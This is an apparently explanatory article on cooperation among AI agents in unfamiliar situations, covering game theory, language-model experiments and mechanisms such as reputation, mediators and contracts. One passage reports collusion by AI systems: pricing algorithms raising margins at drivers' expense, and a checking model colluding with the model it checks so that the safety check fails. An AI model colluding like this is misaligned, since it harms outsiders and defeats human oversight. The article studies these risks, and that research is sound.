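# Cooperation among AI agents in situations unlike their training

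## Cooperation, training and unfamiliar situations

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, toward a goal set by its developers or users. AI agents increasingly interact with one another, as when they trade in the same markets, set competing prices, or write parts of the same software. Research on cooperation among them draws on game theory and machine learning. Much of it concerns the problem that agents who cooperate well with the partners and tasks they were trained on often stop cooperating when something changes.

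In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to carry onions to a pot in a small simulated kitchen. The pair shared 1 point for each onion picked up and 10 for each onion put in the pot, while each agent individually lost 0.2 points for a movement and 2 for a collision. The researchers ran the training 30 times from different random starting points, using a standard learning method. In all 30 runs, one agent ended up doing the work while the other avoided moving and collected the shared points. This worked well within each pair. The researchers then paired agents from different runs, changing nothing else, and pairs made up of two idle agents scored poorly.

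### Policies, rewards and language-model agents

Training gives such an agent a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent observes. A reward is a number that the designers attach to an event, such as an onion landing in the pot. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. The agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to higher total rewards become more likely.

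A language-model agent is built around a model that developers trained mainly to continue text and then tuned to follow instructions. A surrounding program describes the situation to the model in words, reads the reply and carries out the action the model chose. In many experiments on cooperation, the model is not trained on the game and gets only a prompt with the rules and the history of play.

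### Dilemmas and coordination problems

How hard it is to cooperate depends first on what the agents stand to gain. The standard example of a hard case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used throughout, the payoffs are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
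| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional names: the temptation to defect (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the "sucker's payoff" (S = 0). A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A situation where each agent gains by not cooperating, but all do worse if none cooperates than if all do, is called a social dilemma. Repeating the game can make cooperation rational if the players care enough about later rounds.

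Driving poses a different problem, because neither driver has any reason to cheat. Suppose two drivers each get 1 point if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 if they do not. There are two equilibria, left and right, and the payoffs favour neither. The drivers need a convention, which is one of several possible ways to coordinate and works because everyone follows the same one. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, usually backed by approval or sanction. This backing matters most when people would gain by breaking the rule. A driver on an American road doesn't want to drive on the left, whereas a fishing crew that keeps to its quota could earn more by exceeding it.

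In a pure coordination problem, the agents must want the same outcome, which is stricter than wanting the same thing. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that two contestants for a single prize want the same thing but have opposed interests. Most real interactions are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

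The kitchen is a mixed-motive case, and Qu and colleagues analyse a simplified game that explains its odd result. Both agents get 1 point if at least one of them works, but each agent loses 0.4 points for working. If its partner works, an agent gets 1 point by idling and 0.6 by working, but if its partner idles, it gets 0.6 by working and nothing by idling. One worker and one idler are therefore a stable pair, whichever agent works, because neither gains by switching. Training settles on one of these two arrangements, and two agents that both learned to idle get nothing when paired.

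A similar failure can occur when no agent shirks. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a small game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and score by standing on different green squares. They trained agents by self-play, with copies of themselves as partners. Write V(π, ρ) for the score a team expects when one member follows policy π and the other follows ρ. Self-play searches for the policy that maximizes V(π, π). It does not optimize V(π, ρ) for a ρ from a different training run, which is the score that matters when separately trained agents are paired. One run can produce the convention "red goes up, blue goes down" and another the reverse. Either convention works when both agents follow it, but a team with one agent from each run sends both to the same square.

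### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. It can take several forms, and an agent may cope with one and fail at another. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a foraging task in which agents that had trained with many goal positions handled new positions well but did worse with new partners.

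The co-players can change, as they did in the kitchen. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five commercial language models in a game and finds the same weakness. Six players start with 40 units each and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, almost always by contributing exactly 2 units each per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six copies, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B tends to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which leaves the pool at 118.

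The task or environment can change while the partner stays the same. Jha and colleagues also trained agents against a varied set of partners on one fixed grid. These agents adapted to new partners on that grid but failed once the green squares moved.

Changing the payoffs can change what a sensible agent would do. In the pool game, if everyone pays an equal share of 20, everyone keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal at p = ½, so a group that cares only about average earnings should pay nothing when p is lower and meet the target exactly when p is higher. Human groups in the original version of the experiment shifted in this direction, reaching the target in half their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

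Interactions also differ in length and in how much of them the agents can see. When players know which round is the last, defecting in it brings no later penalty. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. *SODE* (2026) cites earlier research in which cooperation often collapsed near a known end for this reason. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied how many past rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma a model could read. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6% with eighty. Across seven models and four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations, while cooperation stayed at 95% or more in the other ten.

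The number of agents matters too. Qu and colleagues trained simulated warehouse robots in groups of four and tested them in groups of up to ten. With the standard learning method, deliveries fell quickly as the floor filled up and the robots collided more often.

Finally, rewording a game or rescaling its payoffs can change how much models cooperate. In the pool game, one rephrasing that kept every rule cut Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6, but hardly changed the other four models' contributions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by a constant, which leaves the incentives as they were, changed how often models cooperated.

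Researchers know exactly which situations are new to an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They usually do not know this for language models, because the training text is vast and mostly unpublished, and it surely contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters therefore change one feature of a situation at a time and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This measures how sensitive the model is to the change, but it is weaker evidence of whether the situation was unfamiliar.

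### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination (failing to cooperate despite a shared objective), conflict and collusion. To demonstrate miscoordination, they tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on the rules for making way for emergency vehicles, one on American rules (pull over to the right) and one on Indian rules (pull over to the left). Although each specialised model had learned a rule that works on its own country's roads, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for the untuned models.

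Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for at least one agent without being worse for another. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, because each agent gets 1 when both could have had 3. One-sided exploitation does not, because the exploiter gets 5 and the other agent 0, and every alternative would give the exploiter less. A typical conflict is the ruin of a shared resource. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed a fishing lake, a pasture and industrial pollution. Even the best models at the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

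Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders. Two petrol stations on the same road can face the payoffs in the table above, with "cooperate" standing for a high price and "defect" for undercutting. Mutual cooperation then benefits the stations and harms drivers. German stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and a study that Hammond and colleagues describe found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. This evidence for collusion is indirect because it consists of higher margins, not a visible agreement. But algorithms can arrive at high prices without an agreement if each learns that undercutting is unprofitable.

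A higher rate of cooperation is not always an improvement. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on agents not cooperating. For instance, when one model checks another's work, the check fails if the two collude. More cooperation can also waste the group's resources. In the pool game, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both met the target every time, but Grok 4.20 kept contributing to a pool that was already full. Its expected earnings were 5 units per player, compared with 20 for Gemini.

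Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' objectives and may get worse as agents become more capable.

### Why good results in training leave the rule open

An agent trained by self-play on a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up cooperating in every round. It may have learned to cooperate always, or it may have learned tit for tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. Both rules earn 3 points a round in self-play, and because neither player ever defects, it is impossible to tell from those games which rule the agent learned. Against a co-player that always defects, the two rules produce different moves from the second round. Over ten rounds, unconditional cooperation earns 0 points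 and tit for tat earns 9.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of a network can do equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which version training produces depends on chance and on the learning method's built-in biases. In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and during training an expert partner often showed the way. Visiting the spheres in the right order and following the partner therefore led to the same behaviour. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and incurred repeated penalties. It scored far below a policy of random moves, although it could observe every penalty.

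The rewards in that experiment were correct throughout, so better rewards would not have helped. Correct labels do not determine which rule an agent learns either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge computer code from labels that are always right. The agent may learn to predict whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say. More varied training helps when it includes situations in which the candidate rules disagree, but designers have to think of those situations in advance. It is uncertain how often agents learn the wrong rule. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that there is still no predictive account of which goals agents carry into new situations.

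In the pool game, groups of GPT-5.6 Luna and groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Either model might have been responding to the risk or just splitting the target evenly. To separate these explanations, Huynh and colleagues set the risk to zero, where contributing protects nobody. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed 20 units per player, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed none. However, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed practically the same amount at a risk of 0.1 as at 0.9.

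## When repeated interaction makes cooperation rational

An agent that stops cooperating after its situation changes may have made a mistake or responded sensibly to new incentives. Telling which requires knowing when cooperation is in the agent's interest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this depends on the payoffs, how likely the game is to continue, and how the other player responds to defection.

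### The chance of another round

Suppose that after each round the same two agents play again with probability δ, the continuation chance. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is 2.5 rounds when δ is 0.6. A payoff in the next round counts for only δ times its value, because that round may never come, and a payoff two rounds ahead counts for δ² times its value.

Let both agents follow permanent retaliation, which game theorists call "grim trigger": cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. An agent that always cooperates with such a partner can expect

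R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, which is what the defector loses in each later round. We only need to check a defection in the current round, because every round before the first defection looks the same to the agent. The threat is credible because an agent that expects its partner to defect for good does best by defecting too. Friedman (1971) showed more generally, in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium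 of the one-shot game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium for good.

With the standard payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986) uses a version of the dilemma with the same threshold to show how abrupt the change can be. Below 1/2, constant defection is the only equilibrium of their game, and at exactly 1/2 many others appear. With the standard payoffs, some cooperation is possible below 1/2, because two agents can take turns defecting while the other cooperates. The agent who cooperates gets 0 in that round and 5 in the next, which is stable from δ = 1/4 upwards. Each agent averages about 2.5 a round, compared with 3 if both always cooperate.

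P might rise from 1 to 2 if both agents gain a better fallback for when cooperation fails. Cooperating agents still get 3 each per round, but retaliation now hurts less, so the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 2/3. For a pair with a continuation chance of 0.6, cooperating throughout is worth 3/0.4 = 7.5. Defecting was worth 5 + 0.6 × 1/0.4 = 6.5 before the change and is worth 5 + 0.6 × 2/0.4 = 8 after it, so cooperating throughout is no longer an equilibrium. Taking turns doesn't work either, because it now also needs a continuation chance of at least 2/3.

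How well an agent does with its trained habit depends on its partner. If both agents keep playing permanent retaliation, each still earns 7.5, so a test that pairs the agent with its own copy will not reveal a problem. A partner that works out the new incentives will defect at once and earn 8. The agent with the old habit then gets 0 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 3. It would have earned 5 by defecting from the start. An agent that had learned to cooperate unconditionally would get nothing, and its partner would get 12.5.

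For this pair, cooperation remains rational as long as P, the payoff for mutual defection, is no higher than 1.67. If the continuation chance is 0.9, the limit rises to 2.78, close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. Longer relationships therefore allow larger changes in payoffs before cooperation stops being rational. Multiplying every payoff by the same constant doesn't change the continuation chance needed for cooperation, although some language models respond to such rescaling.

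The threshold also depends on how the partner retaliates. Against tit for tat, an agent can defect once, accept one round of punishment and then resume cooperating. It earns 5 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of the 3 and 3 it would have earned by cooperating. Tit for tat therefore deters this defection only if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, which means δ must be at least 2/3. With the original payoffs and a continuation chance of 0.6, permanent retaliation sustains cooperation but tit for tat does not. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) gives both conditions in general form. It also reports that people in laboratory experiments cooperate more when they expect more rounds, when cooperation brings larger benefits relative to its cost, and when errors are rare. The conditions therefore have some predictive value for humans, though meeting them only makes cooperation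 possible and does not guarantee that anyone will choose it.

### A known last round

A game with a continuation chance of 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, and cooperation is easily an equilibrium. If the agents know instead that there will be exactly ten rounds, they defect in the last round and therefore in every earlier one, by the reasoning in the previous section, which game theorists call backward induction. Each agent then gets 10 points instead of 30. Fudenberg and Maskin note that constant defection is the only equilibrium at any fixed length, so extending the game to a thousand rounds would not help.

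People often cooperate in long finite games anyway. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson proposed one explanation in the early 1980s: players are not sure what sort of opponent they face. Suppose the partner is committed to permanent retaliation with probability q, and otherwise always defects. Over ten rounds, an agent that always defects scores 14 against the retaliator and 10 against the defector. An agent that cooperates until either its partner defects or round ten begins, and defects from then on, scores 32 against the retaliator and 9 against the defector. Opening with cooperation does at least as well on average if 18q ≥ 1 − q, which means q must be at least 1/19. With a hundred rounds, the threshold falls to 1/199.

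A purely self-interested partner then also has a reason to imitate a retaliator by cooperating for a while, which strengthens the case for cooperating early. But this conclusion depends heavily on which irrational types the players think they might face. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, however unlikely the irrationality is, varying its kind can produce any outcome that an endless game would allow. An agent trained among retaliators could therefore be right to cooperate in a ten-round game with them but wrong to do so in a new population that has none.

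### Mistaken and misread moves

So far, agents have always made the moves they intended and seen each other's moves correctly. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players each have a small probability ε, on every move, of doing the opposite of what they intended. If one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the agent that made the mistake copies its partner's earlier cooperation. The two then take turns defecting until another error occurs. If that error turns an intended defection into cooperation, the pair returns to mutual cooperation. If it turns an intended cooperation into defection, both agents defect until another error makes them take turns again.

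The pair leaves mutual cooperation with probability of about 2ε per round, always for a feud, and leaves mutual defection in the same way. It leaves a feud with probability of about 2ε too, half the time towards mutual cooperation and half the time towards mutual defection. For these flows to balance, the pair must spend a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half in a feud and a quarter in mutual defection. A feud pays each agent 2.5 a round on average, so the long-run payoff is

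¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This equals (R + S + T + P)/4, the expression that *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives for tit for tat with errors. Two agents that chose their moves by tossing coins would earn the same. The result does not depend on the error rate, which is why *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) concludes that performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Rarer errors only postpone the decline, but the delay matters in practice. If 1% of moves go wrong, about four in five ten-round games contain no error. Permanent retaliation fares worse over long games, because one error ends cooperation for good and leaves the pair with about 1 point a round.

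Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner but makes defection cheaper for the partner. Suppose the partner defects once and then cooperates. It gains T − R = 2 immediately. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S = 3 if it happens. In a game that is almost certain to continue, the single defection doesn't pay as long as

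2 ≤ 3(1 − q), that is, q ≤ 1/3.

A partner who always defected would earn 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q a round, which exceeds 3 only if q is above 1/2. The stricter limit is therefore 1/3. When q is 1/3, a mistaken defection leads on average to two retaliatory defections before the pair resumes cooperating.

If the game may end, the expected punishment is multiplied by δ and the condition becomes 2 ≤ 3δ(1 − q). The table shows the results for different amounts of forgiveness. The last column comes from a payoff formula by Nowak and Sigmund, which Grim (1996) reprints in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*.

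| Chance of forgiving a defection | Continuation chance needed, ignoring errors | Long-run payoff per round if 1% of moves go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit for tat) | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 2.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 2.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.97 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first tenth, so a designer who doesn't know how long future games will last loses very little by choosing a forgiveness rate well below the limit.

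The limit on forgiveness also depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.5, the limit falls to 1/6, and an agent that learned to forgive a third of defections becomes worth exploiting. Under the standard payoffs, evolutionary simulations also favour forgiving about a third of defections. Grim repeated Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 experiment with 121 strategies that spread in proportion to their success. Strategies that almost always defected led at first, but an imperfect tit for tat had nearly eliminated them by the 250th generation. It was then replaced by strategies that forgave 10%, then 20% and finally 30% of defections. But when Grim placed the players on a grid, where each met only its neighbours and copied the most successful of them, the favoured rate roughly doubled, to about 2/3.

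Besides generosity, another way to recover from errors is contrite tit for tat, which keeps track of each player's standing. A player that defects without provocation falls into bad standing, accepts one round of retaliation and regains good standing by cooperating. Two contrite players recover from a mistaken move within two rounds. But if one of them misreads a move, they disagree about who is in bad standing, and Boerlijst and colleagues show that they then alternate retaliation just as tit for tat players do. A strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round, corrects both kinds of error. However, it is stable only if T + δP < R + δR. With the standard payoffs, that would require δ to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

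The best repair also depends on the other players. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) reports tournaments and simulations in which generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit for tat did even better among players that had adapted.

### Strangers and larger groups

Retaliation also requires the victim to meet the offender again, or someone else to punish the offender. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when agents meet a new, anonymous partner in each round and know only their own experience, conditions that seem to rule out both. An agent that meets a defector starts to defect against everyone. Its victims do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it.

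This threat takes effect slowly, because when agents meet in pairs, the number of defectors can at most double in each round. In a community of 100, defection needs at least seven rounds to reach everyone. Until then, the first defector keeps meeting agents that still cooperate, and takes 5 points from each. The agents must also be willing to spread defection, even though each could help to contain it by continuing to cooperate. A single mistaken defection can ruin cooperation for the whole community, so this equilibrium is a poor safeguard for agents that sometimes err. Kandori's other main result is much stronger. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically, it can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome.

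Duffy and Xie (2016) study a version in which the community splits at random into groups of n each round, and each group plays a dilemma together. One advantage of larger groups here is that a defector alerts more agents. In a community of 100, a defector alerts one other agent in a pair but 49 in a group of 50.

In a fixed group where every agent sees every move, cooperation is usually harder to sustain as the group grows. Suppose each of N agents can keep 1 point or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. If all contribute, each gets 1.5. An agent that keeps its point gets 1 plus its share of what the others contributed, but everyone then retaliates by keeping their points and gets 1 a round. By the threshold formula, cooperation is rational only if the chance of another round is at least (N − 1.5)/(1.5(N − 1)), which is 0.33 for two agents, 0.56 for four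 and 0.63 for ten. Larger groups also suffer errors more often. If 1% of moves go wrong, a pair suffers an error about once in 50 rounds and a group of ten about once in ten, and the retaliation harms every agent, including those that made no error. More generally, Hilbe and colleagues report that in group dilemmas of this kind, the share of strategies that sustain cooperation without being exploitable shrinks as the group grows and expands as players remember more rounds.

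Small changes in a group's circumstances can have large effects on cooperation. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a model in which agents on a social network learn of defections through their neighbours. An algorithm finds the largest set of agents that can sustain cooperation. Gradually varying the parameters made this set jump from all the agents to none. Tests at a few settings that readily support cooperation could easily miss such a drop.

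### Many equilibria

When cooperation is an equilibrium, it is almost never the only one. By the folk theorem, a combination of average payoffs can be sustained in an equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game if the players are patient enough, provided that some sequence of moves could produce those payoffs and each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure P = 1 by defecting, so any feasible pair of averages qualifies if both are above 1.

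The proof constructs strategies in which the players follow the sequence of actions that produces the desired payoffs and punish anyone who departs from it. Punishing must also be worthwhile for the punishers. Friedman's punishment, a permanent return to the one-shot equilibrium, meets this condition and is enough for the prisoner's dilemma. In other games, the players can push a defector below its one-shot equilibrium payoff, but doing so may lower their own payoffs. In Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player proof, both players punish for a limited number of rounds and restart the punishment if either fails to carry it out. Their proof for three or more players requires enough variety in the possible payoffs for the group to reward those who punished.

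With a continuation chance of 0.9 and the standard payoffs, the equilibria include cooperating in every round, defecting in every round, taking turns to defect, and a cycle in which both agents cooperate for two rounds and agent A alone defects in the third. This cycle pays A an average of 3.67 per round and B an average of 2. B accepts it because the alternative is mutual defection, which pays 1 per round.

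Suppose now that A learned the lopsided cycle with one partner, that B learned equal cooperation with another, and that both retaliate permanently against any departure from what they learned. The two cooperate for two rounds. In the third, A defects as its cycle prescribes, B treats this as a breach, and both defect from then on. Each agent had learned a cooperative equilibrium and would have done well with its old partner. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if each player follows the equilibrium that is slightly better for itself, the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor good for anyone. They add that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection in repeated games even though cooperative equilibria exist. This is probably because untrained agents don't retaliate consistently, so defection earns more at the start and the agents never discover what steady cooperation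 would earn.

Some theorists have looked for a reason to expect the good equilibria. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) analyses populations in which more successful strategies spread, players are very patient and errors are rare. Unforgiving strategies lose payoff after errors, and forgiving ones are better at repelling invaders. This favours forgiving strategies but does not single one out. Boerlijst and colleagues ran 100 simulations from a population of constant defectors, with T set to 5.5. All ended in cooperation, but 79 settled on contrite tit for tat or close variants and 21 on a rule called Remorse, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when the player itself is in bad standing. When errors are rare, either rule earns about 3 a round against its own kind. Paired with each other, they earn about 2.86, a small loss that occurs even though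 both rules are cooperative and can correct mistakes.

### Telling the cases apart

Cooperation may fall after a change because it is no longer an equilibrium. This is true for the pair with a continuation chance of 0.6 once P rises to 2, and for agents told which round is the last. An agent that defects in these cases is responding correctly to its incentives. Training it to cooperate regardless would produce the same habit that made the earlier agent lose 2 points. The incentives themselves have to change, for example through longer relationships or the mediators and contracts discussed in the next section.

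In other situations, cooperation is still an equilibrium, but the agents fail to reach it. Examples include the lopsided and the equal cooperator, and learners that never get past mutual defection. Similarly, in the previous section's pool game, the mixed group usually fell just short of the target at a high risk of catastrophe, even though meeting it was in every player's interest. The incentives in these cases are adequate, but the agents need a better way to settle on one equilibrium or recover from a bad start.

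Finally, cooperation can survive because the agents change strategy. If errors appear in a long game, two tit-for-tat players can raise their payoff from 2.25 back to nearly 3 by becoming more generous. If instead the chance of another round falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even tit for tat punishes too little to deter defection, but permanent retaliation still deters it. An agent that keeps using a generous rule from long, noisy games will be exploited in short ones, and an agent that keeps using a harsh rule from short games will end up in endless retaliation in long, noisy ones. A test that checks whether agents still make the moves they learned would count a successful adjustment as a failure.

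The cooperation rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. An experimenter can first calculate whether cooperation is still an equilibrium under the new conditions. If it is, the experimenter can then pair the agent with a scripted co-player that cooperates and reliably retaliates, so that steady cooperation is the agent's best reply. An agent that still defects after enough rounds to learn this has failed to find the cooperative equilibrium. If it cooperates with the scripted player but not with its usual partner, the problem comes from how the two agents' strategies interact.

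## Reputation, mediators and contracts

Agents that meet only once cannot retaliate against each other, but outside mechanisms can still make cooperation rational. A reputation record lets an agent's later partners punish it for defecting, a mediator acts for agents that delegate to it, and a binding contract makes payments depend on what each agent does.

### A reputation record

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that reputation can sustain cooperation when agents meet a new partner every round. Under the kind of rule used in the proof, a public record labels each agent good or bad, and all agents start out good. Two good agents cooperate with each other, but if either agent is bad, both defect. A good agent that defects on a good partner becomes bad permanently.

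An agent that cheats a good partner earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, just as it would against a single partner that retaliates permanently. The condition for cooperation is therefore the same, δ ≥ 1/2, but δ is now the chance of another round with any partner. At δ = 0.8, cooperating throughout is worth 3/0.2 = 15 and cheating is worth 5 + 0.8 × 1/0.2 = 9.

The record has to contain more than each agent's own moves. If A cheats B, and C later defects on A as punishment, a list of C's moves shows only a defection. Partners who can't see that A was bad will think C is a cheat, so C would do better not to punish A. The labels solve this because defecting on a bad agent leaves C's label good.

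### A mediator

A mediator acts for agents, but only for those that agree to it. It first announces what it will do. Each agent then decides whether to play for itself or delegate, and the mediator sees who has delegated and makes their moves. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The row player's payoffs are then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
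|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Delegate** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other agent delegates too. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium as long as R is at least P. The agents need no future rounds, and the temptation T doesn't matter, because neither agent can defect against one for whom the mediator is cooperating. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by delegating if the other defects.

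The mediator must not cooperate on behalf of a lone delegator, because the other agent would then earn 5 by defecting and only 3 by delegating. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained mediators alongside the agents they were meant to serve. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to delegate, or stayed out to exploit those that had delegated. They addressed this by adding constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent.

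Mediators that rely on punishment can also work poorly in larger groups. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, describe a "punishing mediator" that produces the desired outcome if everyone delegates and otherwise uses the agents that delegated to punish the rest. While many agents are still learning, they rarely all delegate at once. If each of 20 agents independently delegates 95% of the time, all 20 do so in only 36% of rounds, and in the other rounds the punishment can hurt delegators too. McAleer and colleagues instead propose a mediator that only tries to improve the delegators' own payoffs.

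### A binding contract

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study contracts that change agents' rewards without restricting their actions. One agent proposes payments that depend on what each agent does, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. The payments then follow automatically from the agents' actions.

Suppose the contract makes any defector pay t points to the other agent. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 − t and cooperating earns 3, so cooperating is better if t is more than 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1, because the two payments cancel, so cooperating is better if t is more than 1. With t = 2.5, cooperating is therefore better whatever the other agent does. Both agents gain by signing, because each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. However, an agent that expects the other to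 refuse loses nothing by refusing too, so it is also stable for both to refuse.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger result for games in which every agent observes the full state. If the range of possible contracts is wide enough and only one agent makes proposals, total reward is as high as possible in every equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats. That reward can still be split very unequally. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer can demand a signing fee of almost 2, leaving the proposer with nearly 5 and its partner with barely more than the 1 it would get without a contract. The guarantee of maximum total reward no longer holds if several agents can make proposals.

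The researchers also trained agents in a simulation called Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning brings no reward. The contracts rewarded agents for each piece of waste they removed. Agents that first practised under randomly chosen contracts received at least as much total reward as a central controller trained to maximise that total.

### CoopEval

CoopEval compares these devices, and ordinary repetition, on the same language models. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The public goods game has three players, who each face the previous section's choice between keeping a point and contributing it to a shared pool. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that amount. Otherwise, the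 player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2 and the other gets that number minus 2, so each has a reason to undercut the other. In the trust game, one player chooses whether to invest and the other chooses whether to share the returns.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. In the repeated and reputation conditions, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round and showed the last three rounds. In the reputation conditions, the co-players changed every round. One version showed the co-players' past games, and a fuller version also showed the histories of the agents those co-players had played. In the mediator and contract conditions, each player proposed a design, the players voted, and the winning design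 applied to a single game.

The scores below are average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. All columns except the last are for an even mix of the six models.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection by payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
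| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, co-players' games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
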